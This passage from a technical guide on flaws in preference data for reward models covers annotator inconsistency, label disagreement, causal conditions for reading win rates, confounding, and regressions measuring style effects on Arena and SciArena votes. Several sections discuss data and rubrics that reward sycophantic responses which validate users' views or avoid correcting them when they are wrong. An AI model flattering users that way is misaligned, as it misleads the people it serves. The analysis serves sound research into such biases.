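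The same thing can happen when the annotator is a language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce rubrics that reward sycophancy, and 20 random values gave mixed results. The experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding guideline can reward sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

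The order of the questions also affects the scores. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from annotators who had first checked for errors with scores from annotators who had not. The scores from those who had checked were more closely related to almost every kind of error. A developer who cares about accuracy can therefore ask annotators about facts before asking for a preference.

The way annotators are recruited and trained can spread a taste in style through a whole dataset. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI selected data labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. This makes labels more consistent but also favours annotators who share the researchers' tastes in style. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company supplied annotators for general, science and code prompts, and another for multilingual prompts. The first group mostly gave clear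 preferences, while the second group's labels clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference.

### Choices without a settled preference

Sometimes an annotator has no preference to report. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the model greeted them and offered help.

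Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had rated an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of them, including the greeting, as non-attitudes, in which the annotator had no real preference and answered because the task required it. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which are unsettled views that people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one annotator gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four were measurement artefacts, in which the rating process had failed. In one of these, an annotator gave both 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, probably because they had read it carelessly at least once. The last case looked like a genuine opinion that was still forming.

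These proportions apply only to ratings that were already inconsistent, and classifying those ratings involves judgement. The researchers count an inconsistent rating as a non-attitude when the content offers no plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes is close to true by definition.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When the same annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Some of this link could be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything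 close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Both datasets contain ratings of single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people are more likely to have stable preferences when one of two responses is clearly better. The risk of inconsistency is greater for close pairs. But inconsistency alone doesn't make a style feature predict the label. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality and that annotators can identify the better response in 60% of pairs. If they choose at random in the other 40%, the longer response wins half of all pairs. If they instead choose the longer response in 70% of those uncertain pairs, it wins 58% of all pairs, and the whole correlation comes from pairs in which they couldn't tell which response was better.

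A tie option would let annotators leave such pairs undecided, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* notes that preference datasets seldom allow indifference, because indifference seems to convey no useful information. A tie would often be the honest answer, since *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that even trained annotators following a structured protocol kept meeting pairs where they couldn't confidently pick a winner. HelpSteer3-Preference let annotators say that neither response was valid, but not that two valid responses were equally good. Several people judged each pair, so the researchers could still identify some ties, and they excluded from reward-model training any pair whose average preference rounded to zero.

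Annotators' written reasons are poor evidence of whether style influenced their choices if people can also write convincing reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between responses and explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants reported only 9% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text to notice a swap. Their original choices may still have been sincere.

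### Taste and error in disagreements

Labels from several annotators on the same pair can help separate differences of taste from mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting those in which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these divided pairs and identified ten causes in four classes. The table gives the percentage of divided pairs with each cause, and one pair can have several.

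| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20 | 22 |
| Style | Verbosity | 38 | 44 |
| Style | Format | 20 | 32 |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Style | Complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4 | 4 |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
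| Refusals | The responses refuse in different ways | 20 | 0 |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14 | 24 |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and errors contribute to a minority of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, and may have attributed some disagreements to style when one annotator had spotted a false claim that the researchers missed.

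Disagreements between annotators need different remedies depending on whether they come from error or taste. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses are 356 and 53 words long. If annotators disagree because some of them missed a false claim about silver, giving everyone a fact-check should bring their choices closer together. If they disagree because they want different amounts of detail, a fact-check won't help, and the developer has to decide whose needs the training target should cover.

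Length predicts the label when more annotators prefer long responses than short ones, or the reverse. If the two groups are the same size, their choices cancel out in the pooled data. Adding annotators and taking a majority vote reduces random error, but it also strengthens any preference that most of them share. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good responses. The longer one wins 60% of such pairs with one annotator per pair, 65% with a majority vote of three and 68% with a majority vote of five.

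Majority labels also don't show how divided the annotators were. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the majority labels in MultiPref. On average, it gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and a 66% chance when most of them called the pair a tie. Its predictions were about as decisive on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where they agreed.

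Agreement in a published dataset may be high partly because the developer removed labels that disagreed. Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that agreed best for each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. They report agreement of 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Zhang and colleagues restored the disagreements that the earlier HelpSteer2 release had left out, and found agreement of 0.39 there on the same measure. The datasets and rating scales differ, but the gap suggests that much of the higher figure is due to filtering.

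### Questions for an annotation protocol

Before running any statistics, a developer can ask whoever collected the labels these questions. The second column gives the pattern to look for in the data if the answer is no.

| Question | If the answer is no, look for |
|---|---|
| Did annotators have the time, sources and knowledge to check factual claims? | Confident wrong answers that beat hedged correct ones, especially on unfamiliar subjects |
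| Did the guidelines define a good response and give examples? | Style effects that differ between annotators or suppliers, because they understood "helpful" differently |
| Did someone check that the guidelines don't reward style for its own sake? | Wins for code comments, warmth or validation that add nothing to target quality |
| Did the guidelines explain how to judge a response when the user is wrong? | Wins for agreeable responses to invalid claims, especially in personal disputes |
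| Could annotators mark a tie or say that they couldn't judge? | Style effects that are strongest in pairs of nearly equal quality |
| Did some annotators judge the same pair twice, with the order reversed? | Choices that follow the position of a response, which only new repeat judgements can separate from settled preferences |
| Did annotators come from several separately trained pools? | One style preference that nearly all annotators share, along with high agreement |
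| Did the developer keep each annotator's label, including those that disagreed? | Majority labels that favour a style more strongly than individual annotators do |

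## Checking how prompts, responses and annotators were brought together

Careful annotators with good guidelines can still produce misleading labels, because the meaning of a win rate also depends on who judged which prompts and which responses they saw. Most preference datasets are closer to an observational study, in which researchers record what happened to people who chose to take a drug, than to a drug trial, in which researchers assign the drug at random. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore treat the prompt and its two responses as a treatment, and the label as the outcome.

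Let $L(x;y,y')$ be the label an annotator would give on seeing prompt $x$ with responses $y$ and $y'$. It is 1 if they would choose $y$ and 0 if they would choose $y'$. Each annotator has a potential outcome for every possible pair, but the dataset contains only their labels for the few pairs they saw. A developer who wants to predict choices between new responses has to infer the missing labels.

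### When a win rate measures an effect

The recorded labels can substitute for the missing ones if three conditions hold. Capital letters $X$, $Y$, $Y'$ and $L$ denote the prompt, the two responses and the label that actually occurred.

- Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the annotator would give to that pair, so $L = L(X;Y,Y')$. It fails if some annotators saw formatted bullets and others saw raw asterisks, but the dataset stores both as the same text.
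- Unconfoundedness means that the pair an annotator receives is unrelated to how they would judge any pair. In symbols, $L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y')$. This condition concerns who judges the texts, so it can hold even if length and quality go together in the responses.
- Positivity means that every pair has some chance of appearing: $0 < P(X=x, Y=y, Y'=y') < 1$.

Under these conditions, two steps connect what the developer wants to know with what the dataset contains:

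$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y') \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y'] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y']$$

The left side is the share of all annotators who would choose $y$. The first equality holds because, by unconfoundedness, the annotators who saw this pair judge it as the others would, and positivity ensures that some annotators did see it. The second follows from consistency. Writing $p$ for the observed win rate on the right, the Bradley–Terry model then gives the difference in rewards:

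$$r(x,y) - r(x,y') = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 69% of the annotators who saw the two oven answers chose the bulleted one, the same share of all annotators would choose it.

This reward is still the annotators' own, so the three conditions help with sampling correlation and annotator confounding but not with annotator bias.

### From texts to features

Positivity is unrealistic for whole texts because a dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and often only one person judges each pair. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoid this problem by describing texts through latent features, properties that the dataset doesn't list. Some belong to the prompt, such as its topic, and others to the response, such as its length or whether it answers the question.

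They replace positivity with two assumptions. Latent sufficiency says that the features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. Latent positivity says that every combination of prompt features $z^X$ and response features $z$ and $z'$ has some chance of occurring. Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, these give

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid Z^X=z^X, Z=z, Z'=z'].$$

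A developer can then use old pairs with the same features to predict which of two new responses annotators will choose. For example, they can learn how often a short correct answer is chosen over a long wrong one by averaging the choices across all such pairs on the same kind of prompt.

Even this condition is hard to meet, because one yes-or-no feature for the prompt and ten for each response give $2^{21}$ combinations, or about two million. In practice, a reward model also relies on assumptions about how features combine, such as each one adding a fixed amount to the score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that weaker ones may be enough, particularly with data from several environments.

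Sufficiency is also hard to check because a reward model has to learn its features from the text. If it fails to learn a feature that affects preferences, it will attribute that feature's effect to whatever correlates with it.

### Qualities that rarely come apart

Complete answers usually have to be long, so most comparisons pair a long, complete answer with a short, incomplete one. If the long answer wins, the label could equally reflect a preference for completeness or for length. Only pairs in which the shorter answer is more complete can distinguish these two preferences.

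Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive how quickly such pairs disappear. Suppose the differences between two responses on two features follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The share of pairs in which one response is ahead on the first feature and behind on the second is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

That is half of all pairs when $\rho = 0$ and about one in seven when $\rho = 0.9$.

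They measured the effect on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from 17 language models with AI-generated scores for several qualities. They computed each label from two of these scores, weighting truthfulness by 1/4 and instruction-following by 3/4, and withheld the scores from the reward model. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two factors. They tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as in training, and separately on only pairs in which the more truthful response was worse at following instructions, which gave a correlation of −0.8. The second column of the table comes from the formula above and is approximate, since real scores aren't normally distributed.

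| Training correlation | Training pairs in which the factors conflict | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As the training correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, accuracy falls by only 1.7 percentage points on similar data but by 6.7 points on reversed data, so the larger drop is hard to detect from ordinary held-out accuracy. The correlation explains only part of the gap between the last two columns. Even the model trained without it does worse on reversed pairs, probably because the two factors partly cancel and leave a smaller difference in reward.

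Across the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation between the two factors is 0.63, so the third row gives a reasonable idea of what a developer would get by training on the dataset unmodified.

Both factors help determine the label in this experiment, so neither is spurious. The experiment shows that a reward model has trouble weighting two qualities correctly when they seldom conflict. The same difficulty should arise when one of them is a style feature whose correct weight is zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the problem as statistical, because conflicting pairs exist even at a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited data would make the right weights identifiable. Their training set at that correlation would have had roughly 2,200 conflicting pairs, which was evidently too few.

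### When one model writes the winners

A developer can eliminate the informative pairs by taking every preferred response from the same model. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common way to build preference data. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset, for example, uses GPT-4's responses as the preferred ones and responses from LLaMA-13B, a weaker model, as the rejected ones. Because GPT-4's response is always preferred, positivity fails for every trait that always distinguishes the two models, and GPT-4's phrasing predicts the label just as well as its accuracy does.

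This is a sampling correlation, because the choice of model affects both style and quality. Assigning annotators at random wouldn't remove it, and neither would deleting the models' names, since a model's style reveals which model wrote the response. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time on new texts. The distinguishing patterns persisted even after another language model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts.

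Wang and colleagues studied the effects of training on such pairs by applying DPO to six small language models, using 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. A linear classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and the training loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. In another version, the model being trained wrote both responses and a reward model chose between them. The two groups then overlapped much more, and the loss fell gradually.

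All six models resisted harmful requests much better after the second kind of training. The two kinds of training gave nearly the same results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the difference.

The researchers then looked for the features responsible, using pairs whose preferred responses came from the original dataset and whose rejected ones came from the model in training. They matched the average lengths, removed stray formatting, and kept only pairs with equal relevance scores. None of these changes solved the problem. This would be expected if many small features reveal which model wrote a response, because controlling for one leaves the others.

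However, the experiment doesn't prove that authorship was the cause. One version was labeled by a fixed rule and the other by a reward model's scores, and the two also differed in how closely the preferred responses resembled the policy's own writing. The safest models came from data that a linear classifier could separate moderately well, rather than from data with very low separability, perhaps because nearly indistinguishable responses leave too little to learn.

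Drawing responses from many models reduces the problem if each model sometimes wins and sometimes loses. When Wang and colleagues had a reward model pick the best and worst responses from a pool of six or eleven models, the results were mostly better than when one model always supplied the preferred response, but worse than when one model wrote both responses. A developer can check a dataset by counting how often each model's responses beat those of every other model. If one model wins nearly every time, the developer can't tell from those pairs which of its traits annotators value.

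### When annotators write their own prompts

Annotator confounding is likely whenever people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves, as chatbot users do. In the earlier example of medical experts, the pairs with the most jargon go mainly to people who like jargon. Unconfoundedness fails because the pairs people see are related to how they judge.

Recording the annotator's type, $C$, can repair this. The conditions then have to hold within each type $c$:

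$$L(x;y,y') \perp (X,Y,Y') \mid C=c, \qquad 0 < P(X=x,Y=y,Y'=y' \mid C=c) < 1$$

The second condition is overlap, which means that every type of annotator has some chance of judging every kind of pair.

In the earlier example of researchers and casual users, the longer response won 75% of pairs among researchers, 40% among casual users and 68% overall. Suppose 90% of the finished chatbot's users will be casual users. Reweighting the two groups gives $0.9 \times 40\% + 0.1 \times 75\% = 43.5\%$, so the longer response would lose more often than it won. But this calculation assumes that casual users would judge answers to the researchers' questions as they judge answers to their own. If no casual user saw a researcher's question, the data can't show whether this is true.

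A weakness of HH-RLHF is that it pairs each annotation goal almost entirely with one type of prompt. In one part of the dataset, most prompts are ordinary requests for help, and annotators chose the more helpful response. In the other, most prompts are attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and annotators chose the more harmless response.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, supplied the missing combinations by having GPT-3.5 label pairs according to the opposite aim. To check its labels, they also had it label pairs according to the original aim, and it agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time. They report that this is similar to how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators.

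Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary the strength of the confounding. $\rho$ is now the probability that the type of prompt matches the annotator's aim. At $\rho = 0.5$ the two are unrelated, and at $\rho = 1$ they match in every pair, as in the original dataset. For each of six values of $\rho$, they trained three reward models on 30,000 pairs. The models received the annotator's aim as an input, but not the type of prompt. All three used the same fixed numerical representation of the text from the language model Llama-3-8B.

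The base model feeds this representation and the aim into a single network, which outputs a score. In the multi-head model, a shared network first converts the text into a new representation $\hat z$ without access to the aim. Two output networks, or heads, then turn $\hat z$ into scores, one for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. This design reflects the idea that a response has the same features whoever judges it, and that judges differ only in how they value those features.

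The adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from $\hat z$, while the shared network learns to make that guess fail. The guesser minimises its own loss, $\ell_{\mathrm{guess}}$, while the shared network and the two heads minimise

$$\ell_{\mathrm{pref}} - \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{guess}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, and $\lambda$ is the weight on hiding the aim, which the researchers set to 1. Because the prompt type is easy to recognise from the text and is correlated with the aim in training, hiding the aim should also remove information about the prompt type from $\hat z$.

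The table shows accuracy on new pairs. In mismatched pairs, the annotator's aim doesn't fit the type of prompt, such as when an annotator looking for helpfulness judges responses to a harmful request.

| $\rho$ | Base, mismatched | Multi-head, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 67.3% |
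| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

All three models get worse on mismatched pairs as confounding increases, while the adversarial model gets slightly better on matched pairs. The adversarial model's advantage is clearest at $\rho = 0.8$ and $0.9$, where it beats the multi-head model by more than 2.5 percentage points. A small part of that lead may have nothing to do with confounding, since the adversarial model also leads by 0.8 points at $\rho = 0.5$, where the aim and the type of prompt are unrelated.

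At $\rho = 1$, all three models fall below 55% on mismatched pairs, and the adversarial model does worst. The helpfulness head was trained without any helpfulness labels for harmful prompts, and a better architecture can't supply the missing labels. At $\rho = 0.9$, the training data included about 3,000 mismatched pairs, and the adversarial model reached 58.9%.

Comparing values within a column is safer than comparing the last two columns with each other, because GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched pairs and people labelled the matched ones. The experiment was also easier than most real situations because the developer knew every annotator's aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring the aim by asking annotators for their reasons or by using their history.

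### Averaging over annotators with different aims

If the data doesn't record what each annotator was trying to judge, the reward model has to give each response a single score for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for any information that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the annotator's aim or the day of the week. Randomly assigning pairs to annotators would prevent confounding, but the labels would still mix the annotators' different tastes.

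Suppose annotators compare three responses to the same question: a short one, a detailed one and a padded copy of the detailed one. Sixty per cent of them want a quick answer and rank the responses short, detailed, padded. The other 40% want a thorough answer and rank them detailed, padded, short. The short response therefore beats each of the others 60% of the time, and the detailed one always beats the padded one. A reward model that fits these labels as closely as the Bradley–Terry model allows makes the following predictions.

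| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short against detailed | 60% | 42% |
| Short against padded | 60% | 78% |
| Detailed against padded | 100% | 82% |

The detailed response gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer the short one. The reason lies in how the loss balances. If annotators judge every pair equally often, then at the minimum of the loss each response $a$ satisfies

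$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b),$$

where $\hat r$ is the learned score and $p(a,b)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. The predicted wins for each response have to add up to its actual wins, but individual predictions can be wrong. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores must rank responses by their average win rate. That rate is 70% for the detailed response, 60% for the short one and 20% for the padded one.

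Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning follows this rule when annotators compare uniformly sampled pairs and the model can give each response any score. Real reward models share parameters across prompts and are often trained on only two responses per prompt, so they follow the rule only roughly.

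Under the Borda count, the preferred style depends on which other responses the developer collected. Without the padded copy, the short response would beat the detailed one by 60 to 40. The developer could instead replace the padded copy with a clipped version of the short response. Everyone likes the clipped version less than the original, but people in a hurry still prefer it to the detailed response. The short response's average win rate then rises to 80% and the detailed one's falls to 40%. Their order reverses even though no annotator has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

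Comparisons also don't record how strongly annotators prefer an answer. Suppose half of the annotators prefer a bulleted answer to a plain one by 3 points, and the other half prefer the plain one by 1 point. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, the votes split evenly, although the bulleted answer is better by 1 point on average. If the first half preferred the bulleted answer by 1 point and the other half preferred the plain one by 3, the votes would still split evenly, but the plain answer would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no algorithm can always recover average value from comparisons alone.

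A developer can at least test for hidden context with distributional preference learning. This method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. Their summary measure is $r^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. In one version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for reward models trained on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for a mixture of the two. In another version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so no fixed threshold marks a dataset as faulty. It helps to compare $r^2$ with its value on a part of the data in which annotators had the same instructions. A low value also doesn't identify what is missing, since ordinary inconsistency lowers it too.

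The researchers had to mix the two aims across both types of prompt for the test to work on HH-RLHF, because reward models trained on the original labels scored responses by the aim that matched the type of prompt. Confounding can therefore make hidden context undetectable until someone with a different aim writes the same kind of prompt.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) proposes modelling individual users, so that a reward model can adapt to each of them instead of averaging their preferences. This may recover unrecorded differences in taste, but only if users with different tastes have judged similar pairs.

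## Measuring style effects in a preference dataset

A developer can learn which style effects to expect from how the labels were collected, but has to measure their size in the data. This takes four steps: compute how the two responses in each pair differ, tabulate how often the response with more of a feature wins, fit a regression with several features at once, and compare pairs whose responses are equally good.

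### Differences and win rates

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so comparing within pairs keeps prompts that call for long answers from distorting the comparison. The developer puts the two responses in random order, so that the preferred one isn't always first, and subtracts the second response's value on each feature from the first's.

A raw difference can be misleading. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), Li and colleagues note that 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) are nearly the same length, while 20 and 40 tokens are very different. They therefore divide by the sum. If $f(y)$ is the amount of a feature in response $y$, the relative difference is

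$$d = \frac{f(y_1) - f(y_2)}{f(y_1) + f(y_2)},$$

which has a size of 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

The developer then excludes pairs with no difference in the feature and counts how often the response with more of it wins. A later section reports these win rates for lists and jargon in the Skywork data. With 10,000 pairs, a win rate of 65% has a margin of error of about one percentage point, or more if the same prompts and annotators recur. Repeating the count for each type of prompt and annotator can reveal opposite effects that cancel in the total.

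Even precise win rates can be hard to interpret. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, used a language model to classify the tone of responses. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral ones beat negative ones equally often. But very negative responses also beat negative ones 65% of the time. The post's examples suggest a possible reason. Its very negative response correctly dismisses a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, while its negative response is condescending and gets a riddle wrong. If this pattern is common, accuracy explains part of the apparent effect of tone.

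### Several features in one regression

Long responses tend to contain more lists, so a high win rate for lists may partly reflect length. Logistic regression estimates how each feature is associated with winning when the others are held fixed. The version behind Arena's style-adjusted ranking adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta_{m_1} - \beta_{m_2} + \sum_j \gamma_j d_j\Big)$$

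Here $\beta_{m_1}$ and $\beta_{m_2}$ are the strengths of the language models that wrote the two responses, $d_j$ is the normalised relative difference on feature $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is that feature's coefficient. Arena ranks models by $\beta$. The table gives the style coefficients from the two posts. The April 2025 regression also included emoji and tone.

| Feature | August 2024, length left out | August 2024, all four features | April 2025 |
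|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Adding length as a feature reduced the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters, so most of the apparent preference for lists is associated with length. If the features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal response from an equally strong model wins about 56% of the time. Emoji had almost no association with winning (−0.004), and a very positive tone had a small one (0.029).

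Including the models' strengths prevents the length coefficient from reflecting the overall quality of a strong model that generally writes long answers. But $\beta$ describes only a model's average quality. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient will still include some of that difference in quality.

Arena still adjusts for style, according to its *FAQ*, but its changelog entries since April 2026 give no newer style coefficients. A May 2026 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two biases in votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Voters favoured the response on the left, and models from the same organisation as the model in the earlier turns had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias. A similar ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.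 A developer can make these adjustments only if the dataset records where each response appeared, what came before it and how long it took to load. Arena has released its ranking code with an example of the style-adjusted leaderboard, so developers can fit the same kind of model to their own data.

### What a coefficient for citations means

A coefficient's meaning can also depend on the other features in the regression. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, August 2026) illustrates this with answers to scientific questions. It covers 12,249 pairs of answers from SciArena, judged by researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, judged by annotators who had PhDs or were studying for them. It uses mixed-effects logistic regression, which lets baselines and coefficients vary between groups such as fields or pairs of models. This reduces the risk of mistaking a pattern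 specific to one model or field for a general preference.

They measured the diversity of a response's sources by entropy, which is higher when the response cites more sources and spreads its citations more evenly. They also measured the number of citations, the response's length and the share of its content missing from the other response. For ResearchQA, they counted mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. The table shows how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. The last column gives the range across four language models that judged the SciArena pairs.

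| Feature | People, SciArena | People, ResearchQA | Language models, SciArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of sources | +1.8 | +11.7 | +5.2 to +7.5 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 | −12.8 to +1.4 |
| Mismatched citations | – | −10.1 | – |
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 | 0.0 to +11.1 |
| Unique content | +4.2 | −0.2 (not significant) | +9.2 to +18.0 |

The regression holds diversity fixed, so the coefficient for the number of citations describes adding citations without adding diversity. For example, if a response cites four sources once each, citing the same four twice each would increase only the number of citations, while citing eight sources once each would also increase diversity. The negative figures for the number of citations may therefore reflect a dislike of repeated citations rather than of citations in general.

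This may help explain why *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes on chatbots that search the web, found a positive coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because in SciArena a response that leads by one standard deviation on both diversity and number would still be slightly less likely to be preferred. The two studies also cover different users and questions.

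Hou and colleagues stress that their regressions show only correlations. To test the effect of references more directly, they altered the reference list of one response in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. They ran this test on the four language models but not on people. Replacing publication years with future years or wrong past years, or shuffling the words in titles, reduced preference for the altered response by between 5.9 and 20.1 percentage points. Swapping web addresses between references had a smaller effect of 2.0 to 4.0 points, which was significant for only two models.

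All four judges penalised wrong past years more heavily than future years, even though a future year is obviously impossible. They had no access to the sources, so it is unclear how much they were judging the validity of the references. A developer who uses such models as annotators should expect how a reference list looks to influence the labels.

### Hiding the prompt

A regression covers only the features someone thought to include. A prompt-blind test can pick up others, because it trains a classifier on the full text of both responses without the prompt.

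The idea comes from natural-language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues, among others, trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. The answer usually depends on the premise too, but the classifiers did much better than chance. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses to fit a required answer and had left clues in the wording, such as negations in hypotheses meant to contradict the premise.

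To adapt the test to preference data, a developer trains one classifier on the prompt and responses and another on the responses alone, and puts all pairs from the same prompt in either the training set or the test set. If the second classifier does nearly as well as the first, most of what the classifiers can predict about the label can be predicted from the responses alone.

A high score is weaker evidence of a fault here than in natural-language inference. A response that breaks off mid-sentence or says Paris is in Italy is bad under almost any prompt, and a classifier can legitimately use that. A response can also reveal its prompt, as "350 °F is about 177 °C" does. A high score is therefore a reason to look for the features responsible, but the developer still needs the earlier test of target quality to decide whether they are spurious.

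A low score doesn't rule out style effects in the dataset either. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response 70% of the time on technical prompts and 30% on casual ones, and the two types are equally common. Length then doesn't predict preference overall, and a classifier that doesn't see the prompt will miss the pattern unless it can infer the prompt type from the responses.

A stricter version of the test also hides the wording of the responses, leaving only style measurements. In a February 2026 blog post, ascl1u reports a logistic regression on about 98,000 Arena votes with 11 such measurements, including word count, bullet points and scores for hedging and sycophancy. The model predicted the winner with an AUC of 0.656. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The analysis is informal,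 but it suggests that a crude description of style can predict these votes better than chance.

### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy ignores how confident a classifier's predictions are. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, use a measure called usable information, which counts how many bits of uncertainty about the label a given kind of model can remove by using an input:

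$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

$\mathcal V$ is the family of models, $X$ the input and $Y$ the label. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest average of $-\log_2 p$ that a model in the family can achieve without the input, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct label. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average it can achieve with the input. In practice, the researchers fine-tune a small language model, T5-base, once with an empty input and once with the input they want to test, then compare the two models on held-out pairs. If both labels are equally common, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is 1 bit.

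The input can be a whole text or a single feature. In SNLI, a natural-language inference dataset, the full text provided 0.969 bits of information. The words shared by the premise and hypothesis alone provided 0.289 bits, which confirmed a known artefact.

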